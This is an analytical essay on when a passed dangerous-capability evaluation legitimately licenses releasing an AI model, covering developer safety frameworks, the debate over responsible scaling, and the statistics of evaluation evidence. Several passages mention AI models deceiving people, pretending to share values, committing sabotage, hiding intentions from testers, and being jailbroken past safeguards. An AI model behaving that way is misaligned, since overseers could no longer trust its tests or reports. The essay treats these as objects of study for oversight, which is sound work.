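# When a passed AI capability evaluation legitimately licenses deployment

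## What a passed capability evaluation is and how it leads to release

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, a specified kind of serious harm. These evaluations usually cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run them on a new model before release and publish results in a system card, a report released with the model. A model passes if the results suggest that it lacks the capability at the level that matters. The company can then cite the pass as a reason for releasing the model, though people disagree about how strong a reason it is.

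NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that some evaluations measure what a system can do, while others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned. A model can easily show no bad behaviour and still have dangerous capabilities, because a perfectly obedient model will help a malicious user as readily as an honest one.

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, calls a skill dangerous when it weakens a constraint between a particular actor and a particular harm. An impressive skill therefore isn't always dangerous. A model that explains uranium enrichment very well does little for a novice with no centrifuges or uranium, though it might be of real use to a state that has both. So an evaluation has to specify an actor and something that actor can't yet do.

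### From a threat to a score

OpenAI's biology tests show how the steps connect. OpenAI describes them in its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A safety framework is a published policy that ties test results to safeguards and release decisions. The first step is to identify the threat, which here is people outside any government making a known biological or chemical agent and using it for terrorism. The framework covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

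A capability threshold is the level of capability at which a developer or regulator requires safeguards or forbids release. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it gives "novices" (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The help must go beyond what they could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. A higher level, Critical, includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent.

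Nobody can test for High directly, because that would mean letting a novice try to make a pathogen with a model and a laboratory. OpenAI's evaluators use substitute tests. Domain experts wrote tasks for five stages of making a biological weapon, which OpenAI lists as ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The tasks test for critical and sensitive information at each stage, including how to troubleshoot the laboratory processes. The evaluators also check whether the model can work with tools directly, for example by ordering precursor materials over the internet. OpenAI refers readers to the system cards for its o1 model and its Operator agent for more on these tests.

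The evaluators use a version of the model that almost never refuses, since a refusal would hide what the model knows. Before running its automated tests, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold", a score at which it will take seriously the possibility that the model has reached High. This differs from the capability threshold, which is a claim about what a person could do in the world with the model's help. OpenAI acknowledges that it takes judgment to get from a test score to that claim, and it also weighs the rest of the evidence, including how sound the test's methods were.

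Two studies that CSIS cites suggest how wide the gap can be. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants did the work in a laboratory, and access to AI made no significant difference to whether they completed its stages. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so its result offers little reassurance about today's stronger models. Still, a reader who saw only the protocol study would have concluded much more about AI's help than the laboratory trial supported.

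OpenAI staff compile the scores, along with anything that affects how to interpret them, into a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a set of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for what OpenAI calls a deep dive, which might mean probing by human experts, laboratory studies or an assessment by outsiders.

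Substitute tests are often better at showing that a model lacks a capability than at showing that it has one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's safety framework at the time, had a threshold for models able to do the whole job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Because that is hard to test, Anthropic instead tested whether a model could complete a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks without help. A model that fails a fair test of those tasks almost certainly can't replace the researcher, but one that passes might still fall well short.

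OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, makes the same point, but its wording can confuse readers. It uses "passing" an evaluation to mean that the model succeeded at the task, whereas in the debate about releases a pass means that the model was found to lack the capability.

### Three results that people call passing

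In loose talk, nearly every released model has "passed its safety tests". The phrase covers three quite different results.

Sometimes the evidence rules out a dangerous capability. The developer can then make an inability argument: the model is safe to release because it cannot do the harmful thing, even without safeguards. This is a pass in the strict sense. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. Such passes are becoming more difficult to get. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for doing a junior researcher's job, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Rather than rely on those alone, the company published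 a separate report on the risk of the model committing sabotage.

Sometimes the evidence doesn't settle whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and the company adds safeguards as a precaution. Safeguards limit what users can get from a capable model, and include trained refusals, restricted access, and classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers). Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic committed to treating a model as over the threshold whenever it could not show that the model was safely below it. OpenAI reports having done the same with some models, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. In these cases the company has decided to release the model with safeguards whether or not it has the capability. The model hasn't passed the evaluation, because nobody has shown that it lacks the capability.

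Sometimes the company concludes that the model has the capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that it did. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra did not pass in the strict sense, so the case for releasing it had to rest on safeguards, which give a different and more conditional kind of permission than a pass does.

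People confuse these results because in each case the company tested a model, wrote up the findings and released it, but different discoveries would weaken the case for each release. If researchers found a way of prompting that brought out skills the original testers missed, that could undermine the case for a model released because it supposedly lacked those skills. It would do much less to the case for Astra, since OpenAI had already accepted that Astra had the skill. A jailbreak, a trick for getting around the safeguards, would weaken Astra's case but matters little for a model that has no dangerous skills to unlock.

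### The rule for release and who applies it

Anthropic's May 2025 policy, since superseded, had an unusually clear rule for release. The company could release a model if the model's capabilities were sufficiently far below the thresholds. It could also release a model that had crossed a threshold, provided it had put the required safeguards in place and confirmed that the model was still sufficiently far below the next threshold.

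So even release with safeguards required a strict pass at the next capability level up. For example, if a model could give significant help with chemical or biological weapons to people with basic technical training, Anthropic had to protect it against misuse and theft before releasing it. Anthropic also had to test whether the model came near to giving substantial help to a moderately resourced state's weapons programme.

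Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a full assessment. If it wasn't, Anthropic required no further testing, so a modest update could be released because its predecessor had passed. A model counted as notably more capable if its performance in risky domains had improved by at least as much as a fourfold increase in training compute would bring, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting methods had accumulated. The officer in charge could also choose to order a full assessment.

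For a model over that line, Anthropic staff had to show that they had mapped the most likely and consequential threats, that their tests gave strong evidence that the model lacked the relevant skills, and that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources couldn't get sufficiently useful results from it. They also made informal forecasts of how far scores might rise before the next round of tests. If their case fell short, the model counted as over the capability threshold, so the burden of proof lay on whoever claimed that the model was incapable.

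Staff sent their report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee whose job was to see that the company carried out the policy. These two made the final decision. If they chose to go ahead, they shared the decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of Anthropic's governance, before moving forward. The policy did not require the board or the trust to agree before the release.

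Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the same two officers still make the final decision, but they now decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and which release or development plans may follow from it. A Risk Report covers all the company's publicly released models, comes out every three to six months, and has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. A passed evaluation is now one piece of evidence in that broader assessment. Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each release, but it promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public.

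The board and the trust learn of the decision promptly after the officers approve the report. They vote on it only when a major part of the argument for going ahead is that other companies' models pose unavoidable risks anyway. Requiring more approval in that case is sensible, because the argument could excuse almost anything if a company's rivals were careless enough.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. For a model at High or above, the group also reviews a second report, on the safeguards, and can recommend release or ask for more safeguard testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November post, describes one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. The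 post is vaguer than the framework about who conducts these reviews. It says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so it is unclear whether the group sees every case. The arrangement may change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework.

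At both companies, then, the people who run the business decide whether to release a model after its evaluation, whatever requirements a regulator may add.

### Warrant and permission

Critics charge that the executives who read the test results are the same ones who want the product out, and that a pass makes their commercial decision look like a safety finding. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives them some support. It scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most of the companies hedged significant actions such as pausing development with phrases like "may consider", and often it wasn't clear who had the final decision or a veto. The study graded written commitments, not conduct,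 so it can't show that any particular release was wrong, but it suggests that an outsider would struggle to say in advance which test result would have stopped one.

The charge is easier to assess if we distinguish a warrant from permission. A warrant is a good, checkable reason for acting on a test result. Permission is the decision, whoever makes it, that a model may be released. A test can supply all or part of a warrant, but someone still has to give permission, and a release can have either without the other.

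It is less troubling when the evidence warrants release but the company doesn't permit it. Anthropic's old rule allowed it to deploy a model that met the conditions but didn't require it to. In April 2026 Anthropic made explicit that it can pause development whenever it sees fit, even when its policy doesn't require a pause. A company might have excellent evidence that a model can't help with weapons and still not release it because it lies to customers or costs too much to run.

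A company can also permit a release without enough evidence to justify it, which is the case that worries the critics. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company believed it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models, and it may well have been right. But a low score from such a test is weaker evidence than the same score from a thorough one, and a decision to release based on the weaker test would still have permitted deployment.

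## The argument that giving permission is what tests are for

Defenders of capability evaluations don't deny that a pass helps a company release its model. They think it should. A test that never led to a release would just be a ban, and an expensive one. Their reply to the critics has four steps:

1. Some rule has to decide which models a company releases.
2. A rule that gives a yes or a no on the evidence is better than releasing every model or none.
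3. Such a rule must sometimes give a yes.
4. So a yes is no sign of abuse. What matters is whether a dangerous model would have got a no, and whether the company would have obeyed it.

Most of this argument comes from a dispute in autumn 2023 about responsible scaling policies, an early name for safety frameworks. Scaling means training more powerful models, usually with more computing power. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives the standard definition. That definition covers when to stop scaling as well as when to stop deploying.

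Several of the idea's defenders helped create it. Evan Hubinger worked at Anthropic and took part in drafting its policy. Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea, and discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Their arguments may still be good, but the objections deserve full consideration.

### Whether to build at all

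Critics object that the first step starts the argument too late. The step itself seems obvious, since even "release everything" is a rule. But by the time a company asks whether to release a model, it has already built the model, and many people in 2023 thought it shouldn't have. An open letter that year called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

Hubinger (2023), in *RSPs are pauses done right*, replied that anyone who wants a pause must have a condition in mind for ending it, and should press companies and governments to write that condition into their policies. Someone with no such condition wants a permanent stop, which he thought unrealistic because companies and governments would have to give up too much they already valued. Karnofsky's *We're not ready* describes a pause of the kind Hubinger had in mind. It would end once it was clear how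 to make some further progress with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would resume before anyone went beyond that. This pause would include a rule for allowing progress, even though Karnofsky thought the right sequence of pauses and small steps might last decades.

A commenter on Hubinger's post raised a problem that this reply doesn't solve. They worried that the policies "bake in (and legitimise)" the assumptions that training carries a trivial risk of extinction until a model starts to trigger the evaluations, and that for a good while afterwards models will trigger them without threatening humanity's survival. If either assumption is wrong, a company could cause human extinction before its rule applied. The commenter doubted that the next generation of models would be that dangerous, but wouldn't put the risk below 1% for each tenfold increase in computing power, and a 1% risk of extinction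 means 80 million expected deaths.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies a similar dependence in developers' safety arguments. Developers often assume that a model which doesn't show a capability in testing probably can't cause harm with it, and that evaluators will see weaker precursor skills before dangerous ones. A release test can help with the first assumption. The second matters most to someone deciding whether to train the next model, and a test of the current model gives only indirect evidence about that.

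So the first step is true of release decisions but not of the decision to build, because showing that a model is fit for release doesn't show that it was right to train it. Some defenders accept this and extend their rules to earlier stages of development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, a decision that no test of a finished model could have settled.

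*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, written by an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, argues that evaluation organisations have absorbed money and people that could have gone into pushing for regulation. Commenters replied that lawmakers find it easier to require tests that already exist. Neither side offers a measurement, and both effects could be real. Christiano (2023), who had been refining and promoting the idea of responsible scaling policies, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that he would have significant reservations if he thought they made regulation harder.

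### The burden of proof

Much of the second step's appeal comes from the weakness of the alternatives. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes promises that if a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and must delay release or development until it does.

His main example is a model that can advise someone on making a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines a malicious person with a college education but no deep expertise, and with perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. Suppose the model would give this person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. The developer may then deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and must store it securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both shouldn't deploy the model or even keep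 it.

Two people who disagree about AI can both accept this promise. Someone who expects such a model next year will expect strong protections soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive will expect the company to pay for some tests and do little else. They would not agree on a ban, which would suit only the first person, or on unrestricted release, which would suit only the second.

Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who head Google DeepMind and Anthropic, now defend a middle course too. Hassabis proposed an American standards body in a July 2026 essay. Companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and the review might later become compulsory, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. The Indian Express' *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years* quotes him as saying that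 "cautious optimism" is the correct strategy when experts disagree and the stakes are this high. Amodei's November essay called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but he also wanted to slow it down and to have models blocked at certain capability thresholds unless safety had kept pace. Both men's companies sell AI models, so it isn't surprising that neither favours a ban.

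Siméon Campos, who worked on technical standards for AI, thought that the middle course put the burden of proof in the wrong place. He argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023) that whoever creates a risk has to show that it is below an acceptable level, and that not knowing the level counts as failing. American regulators require nuclear reactor designs to have an expected rate of core damage no higher than once in 10,000 years, and the rate for the best operating plants is about once in a million years. Nobody could give such a figure for a large language model, and Campos took that as a reason for more caution.

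Campos also complained that the policies named worrying capabilities without saying how much risk was acceptable. Anthropic's first policy called one danger "unlikely", which might mean one in ten or one in a thousand. Another proposed threshold was a model that would make most people with a life sciences degree as good at developing bioweapons as specialists with doctorates. Campos asked whether it would be acceptable if the model did this for only 10% of them. He saw no way to answer without a stated limit, such as a 1% chance of killing more than 1% of people. *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of Anthropic's policy with British government guidance by the think tank IAPS, also made verifiable risk thresholds its top recommendation.

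*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* goes further on the burden of proof. It argues that companies should have to prove that their research won't kill everyone, but that evaluators let them carry on until an outsider shows that a particular system is dangerous.

This objection confuses two burdens of proof. The first is the burden of persuading lawmakers to restrict AI. A commenter on the essay noted that in common-law countries this falls on whoever wants the restriction. The second is the burden within a release rule. The people who write the rule can place it wherever they like, so an evidence-based rule doesn't have to presume that a model is harmless. Anthropic's 2025 policy placed this burden on the company. Karnofsky would also leave a buffer, making the protections compulsory when tests suggest the dangerous capability is near.

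Campos's complaint about vagueness still applies despite this reply, because making a company prove that its model is safe enough does little good if nobody has decided how safe that is.

Hubinger replied in the comments, agreeing that the existing policies were insufficient. He thought their real disagreement was over whether weak policies now would make stronger laws easier to pass later. Christiano also hoped they would, and wrote that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation. He made an informed but untested guess that a very good policy, well implemented, might cut risk tenfold, though he added that a private company imposing even a 1% risk of extinction could hardly be called responsible. One reader called the tenfold figure "wild" because so much depends on how difficult the underlying problem is.

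Campos doubted that the policies would improve fast enough. He asked for an example of any industry that had raised its standards substantially within five years. Aviation, he said, had taken decades and "crashes after crashes". Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) argues instead that releasing rough risk-management practices early and improving them may be the best hope of reducing risk quickly enough.

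The record so far is mixed. At the start of 2025, a commenter on Hubinger's post saw no likely way for most companies to reach reasonable policies in the time available, and noted that Anthropic still hadn't written its requirements for the next safety level about a year and a half after its first policy. Since then, California and New York have passed laws on advanced AI. Hubinger was right that legislators would get more chances to act, but that doesn't mean they have acted strongly enough.

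### Whether the rule must ever allow a release

The third step doesn't quite follow from the second. A rule that responds to evidence has to allow the release of some possible model, given some possible evidence, but it may still block every model that exists. Similarly, if every house in a town has faulty wiring, a building inspector can honestly refuse to approve any of them.

Hubinger accepted this. He wrote that the best way to bring about a complete stop would be a policy with thresholds that were essentially impossible to meet. He also expected that researchers would eventually be unable to produce the evidence needed to justify permission. He thought they could reliably test what a model was able to do, given careful engineering and further training of the model, but nobody yet knew how to test reliably whether it would try.

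In his plan, capability tests would justify releases only while models were too weak to take over from humans. After that, companies would have to understand their models' inner workings well enough to rule out hidden bad intentions, or stop scaling until they could.

Hubinger's 2023 defence was therefore strongest for models that couldn't do the harmful thing at all. Companies can now show this for fewer of their leading models, as the difficulty of ruling out dangerous capabilities in Claude Opus 4.6 illustrated. Someone who cites his argument to defend releasing a model known to be dangerous is applying it outside the range he gave it.

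Some of his readers wanted a stricter standard even for weak models. One argued that, besides passing tests for every problem anyone had thought of, developers needed strong evidence that no catastrophic problem had gone unnoticed. It is hard to see what could meet that standard. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders argues that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit, and that the people deciding should include some with no conflict of interest. This rule is demanding, but a company could actually follow it and still approve a model that plainly can't do much harm.

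Some people also suspect that the threshold will move whenever a model gets near it. *Retroactive if-then commitments* imagines a promise that a cautious person might have written in 2020 to pause development if an AI appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their values. Models have since done these things, or come close, and companies have continued development. If thresholds always move, every model will be approved regardless of the evidence. But nobody made that promise in 2020, and someone who would have made it might since have learned that the threshold was in the wrong place. That defense is weaker for a company that drops a promise it actually made.

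### Whether companies obey a no

Hubinger's post described companies promising to stop scaling when their models reached certain capabilities, and to resume only after hitting safety targets. A later comment on the post quotes an interview in which Karnofsky was discussing the idea that a company would pause regardless of what its rivals did. He said, "That was never the intent." Commenters also compared two versions of Anthropic's policy. The first said that other companies having dangerous models didn't make it acceptable for Anthropic to have them too. The second let Anthropic consider lowering its required safeguards if a rival posed a serious risk because it had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold.

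Campos had objected to this kind of exception in 2023, calling it the "white knight clause". Under such a clause, a company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals may go ahead with something dangerous to keep them from getting there first, and every company thinks it is more careful. Karnofsky defended such clauses because without them responsible companies would hold back while reckless ones raced ahead. He didn't expect voluntary promises to stop companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities in the long run, so he wanted regulation to follow. Campos wouldn't have relied on voluntary restraint for long either, though he drew a different lesson.

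*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* states its author's belief that no outside evaluation had ever led to a model being blocked, postponed or constrained before release. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was new, Leicht warned that ignored evaluations do lasting damage. Each time evaluators report something alarming and the company releases the model anyway, everyone gets more used to ignoring evaluators. If nothing terrible happens, opponents of regulation can cite the release as proof that the evaluators were wrong. Leicht wanted results to come with a recommendation, ranging from no release at all to release without limits, so that people could later check who had raised a false alarm.

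Events in 2026 show that companies do hold back products they could sell, which makes the sweeping version of this complaint hard to maintain. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its own researchers raised safety concerns. In November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

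These cases still don't provide the evidence that the fourth step needs. OpenAI was worried about unauthorised behaviour, not a dangerous capability crossing a threshold, and Anthropic's own leadership decided to pause. Neither company stopped because of a rule that its executives wanted to break, so we can't tell from these cases whether they would obey such a rule.

Hassabis's proposal has a similar gap. Zvi, in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who was disappointed that the proposal includes a body for judging whether models are dangerous but "no plan for what to do once they are". The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* reports that the body could coordinate a slowdown if necessary. That power partly addresses the gap, but it falls well short of a rule about which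 result keeps a model off the market.

The defenders are right that approving a model for deployment doesn't prove anything sinister. Even a long run of approvals might only mean that the models were harmless. But the fourth step is about what would have happened to a dangerous model, and a run of approvals can't show that either.

### When an honest pass is also publicity

Safety work can be good for business. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of pursuing a strategy of "regulatory capture" based on "fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei were sincere. He also reported a criticism that applies even if they are. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, accused Anthropic of "tractability washing", meaning that when a company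 known for caution builds powerful AI, it makes the project look manageable for everyone else. Passing an evaluation could have that effect even when the result is accurate.

A worrying result can also help a company. Leicht points out that evidence of a dangerous skill is also evidence that a model is capable, and that OpenAI benefits when evaluators find its models capable of scheming and planning. If a company can get good publicity from either result, we can learn very little from the publicity about whether the test was conducted honestly.

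Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's November essay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, concedes that an index provider was adding the stock that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the essay. Its better complaint is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to proceed. The same complaint applies to a passed evaluation. A company can legitimately profit from a true result, provided that outsiders can check it and the company doesn't advertise more than the test established. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, describes its evaluations as not comprehensive and says it doesn't aim to designate any system as "safe".

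### Three developers with the same score

Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each give a new model the same 100 problems about troubleshooting work with viruses. Each company decides that its model might be dangerous if it answers at least 60 correctly. All three models score 35. Each company publishes the score, calls it a pass and releases its model.

Alder's executives had picked the launch date and would have kept to it even if the model had scored 80. The test may have been excellent, in which case the score of 35 is good evidence that this model lacks the skill, and the release may be harmless. But the release didn't depend on the test, and if next year's model scores 80, Alder will release that too.

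Birch's executives would have obeyed a bad result, but their test was never going to produce one. The testers asked each question once, using a version of the model trained to refuse such questions, and it refused most of them. A model able to solve all 100 would also have scored about 35, so the score is almost no evidence of what Birch's model can do.

Cedar's testers worked hard to get correct answers out of the model. If the model had been dangerous, it would have scored above 60, and Cedar would have stopped.

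The critics are right about Alder and Birch, but the defenders are right about Cedar. Nobody can tell from a score of 35 which company they are dealing with, because the companies differ in what would have happened if the model had been dangerous. Outsiders can look for arrangements that would have stopped a dangerous model from being deployed, and the ways Alder and Birch can go wrong suggest what those arrangements are.

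Alder could release a model that scores 80, despite its danger threshold of 60, in two ways. It could decide after seeing the result that the danger begins at 85. To prevent this, the company has to fix its threshold before the test. Alder could also admit that the model has crossed the threshold and release it anyway. To prevent that, someone independent of the company needs the authority to block the release. Both safeguards are needed, because the outsider would have a hard time using that authority if Alder could keep redefining what counted as dangerous.

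A test like Birch's, which no model can fail, can also come about in two ways. The testers may make too little effort to draw out what the model can do, so the second requirement on any test is good elicitation. Even better testers could run the test twenty times, with different prompts and slightly different versions of the model, and publish only the run that scored 35. If the scores vary enough, a dangerous model will eventually produce a low one, and Birch will again have a test that no model can fail. Disclosing failed and repeated tests would expose this.

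The four conditions are a threshold fixed before the test, testing that draws out what the model can do, disclosure of failures and repeat tests, and someone independent who can stop the release. A company could meet any three and still give a meaningless approval by failing the fourth.

Cedar would have stopped on its own, and its model is no more dangerous without an outsider present, so it might object that it needs none of this supervision. But a warrant has to be open to checking, and Alder's executives would also say that they would have stopped. Under these conditions Cedar will lose some time, privacy and control over its launch date, but people who have no particular reason to trust Cedar will be able to rely on its pass.

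## When a pass is evidence that a capability is absent

Cedar's test would probably have exposed a dangerous model, and Birch's wouldn't. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, in *Severe Testing* (2025), calls a test like Cedar's severe.

Mayo requires that the data agree with the claim, and that there be a high probability that the claim would have done worse on the test if it were false. Birch's test meets only the first requirement. Mayo adds that a sincere search for flaws isn't enough, so the test would still fail the second requirement even if Birch's testers had honestly believed in their method.

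A test can be severe for one claim and weak for a slightly stronger one. In Mayo's example, someone measures the temperature of a body of water 100 times and gets an average of 152 degrees Fahrenheit, with a standard error of one degree. If the true mean were only 151, an average of at least 152 would occur about 16% of the time, so the claim that the mean exceeds 151 has passed a fairly severe test. The claim that the mean exceeds 153 has not passed a severe test, because if the true mean were 153, the average would still be above 152 about 84% of the time.

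A model's failure on Anthropic's software tasks can be strong evidence that it can't replace a researcher, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can't help one work faster.

### No evidence found, or evidence of absence

Whether absence of evidence is evidence of absence depends on the test. On Mayo's account, if a test would very probably have detected any effect large enough to matter, finding none is evidence that no such effect exists, but it is very weak evidence if the test would probably have missed one.

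CSIS describes a laboratory trial in which access to AI made no significant difference to 153 participants. If a trial of that size would miss a doubling of a novice's chance of finishing the work half the time, the null result is weak evidence that AI gives no meaningful help. If the trial would detect the same effect 95% of the time, the null result is strong evidence. The reported finding would be "no significant effect" in either case, so a reader also needs to know how large an effect the trial could reliably have detected.

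### What a pass does to the probability

Severity grades the test. Anyone deciding on a release also wants to know how likely it is that the model is dangerous now that it has passed, and Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(dangerous | pass) = P(pass | dangerous) × P(dangerous) ÷ P(pass)

Here a dangerous model is one that has the capability, a safe model is one that lacks it, and P(pass) is the overall probability that a model passes, whether it is dangerous or safe. The figures below are all illustrative.

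Suppose that before the test there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, and that safe models pass 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous, and 855 of the 900 safe ones would pass. If 60% of the dangerous models also pass, then 60 of the 915 models that pass are dangerous, or about 6.6%. With a better test that only 5% of dangerous models pass, 5 of the 860 models that pass are dangerous, or about 0.6%.

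The starting probability matters as much as the test does:

| Chance of danger before the test | After passing the weaker test | After passing the better test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 39% | 5% |

Two people can agree about every detail of a test and still disagree about what a pass means, because one expected the model to be dangerous and the other didn't.

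Mayo would object to the first column because nobody has 1,000 comparable models to count, and because severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. Her article answers van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, who compare hypotheses only by how probable each makes the observed data. On their view, the evidence is the same whether or not the experimenters planned to stop as soon as they liked the result. Mayo thinks this lets a claim count as strongly supported when nobody has seriously tried to refute it.

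For a release decision, Bayesians and Mayo both need to know how often a dangerous model would pass. A Bayesian who learns that a company ran its test twenty times and reported the lowest score has to work out how often a dangerous model's lowest score in twenty runs would be that low. Mayo would ask for the same number. They would still disagree about starting probabilities, but a company can avoid that dispute by publishing its false-pass rate and letting readers supply their own starting probabilities.

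Another of Mayo's objections is harder to answer. Seeing one white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, but it hardly supports the claim that 90% of swans are white, because many other percentages are possible. Similarly, "safe" and "dangerous" leave out many cases. A test might catch nearly every model far above a capability threshold and miss most of those just above it. If a company measured its 5% false-pass rate on a model far above the threshold, that figure would be too low for a model just above it.

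### How small the remaining probability has to be

Let G be the benefit lost by withholding a safe model, and L the net loss from releasing a dangerous one. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous after it has passed, then releasing it has an expected benefit of (1 − p) × G and an expected loss of p × L. The benefit is larger when

p < G ÷ (G + L)

If L is fifty times G, the limit is 1/51, or about 2%. If the chance of danger starts at 10%, a pass on the better test brings it well below this limit, but a pass on the weaker test doesn't. If L were ten times G, the limit would be about 9% and the weaker test would be good enough. If L were a thousand times G, neither test would be good enough.

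This rule is crude. It considers only whether to release the model, when a company can also test further or add safeguards. Applying it also requires someone to have settled how bad a catastrophe would be, which is a question about acceptable risk and not about the test. But the rule explains why the same pass can justify releasing one model and not another.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so whoever accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

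*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) notes that standards for car electronics and aircraft software can specify how much rigour a given level of risk requires. Advanced AI has no such standard, so developers have to decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

One reply to Rudner is that testers should report the evidence and let whoever makes the decision weigh the consequences of error. Mayo likewise separates the evidence from the question of what to do about it. That is a good rule for reporting results, but evaluators can't sensibly decide how many attempts to make or when to stop without some idea of how bad a false pass would be.

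### Counting clean runs

Suppose a model tries a dangerous task n times and fails every time. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This value is the 95% upper bound on the success rate, a result known as the rule of three. After 100 failures, for example, the upper bound is about 3%.

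In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's research lab, Kaur (2026) credits the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to sets of prompts that testers use to try to get harmful answers. AdvBench, a widely cited set, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to any of them, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or one in 174. A model at that bound would still give about 570 harmful answers to 100,000 such requests.

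Kaur also calculates that a model that gives a harmful answer once in every 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of giving none in a 520-prompt test, and that bringing this chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts. These false-pass rates are nearly the same as those in the example above, and here the better test differs from the weaker one only in length.

The number of prompts needed rises quickly as the harm gets rarer. Suppose someone thinks an unsafe release would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. To distinguish a harm rate of one in 100 from one in 200, they would need 915 clean prompts. To distinguish one in 10,000 from one in 20,000, they would need about 92,000. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks can provide good evidence about common harms but far too little about rare, catastrophic ones.

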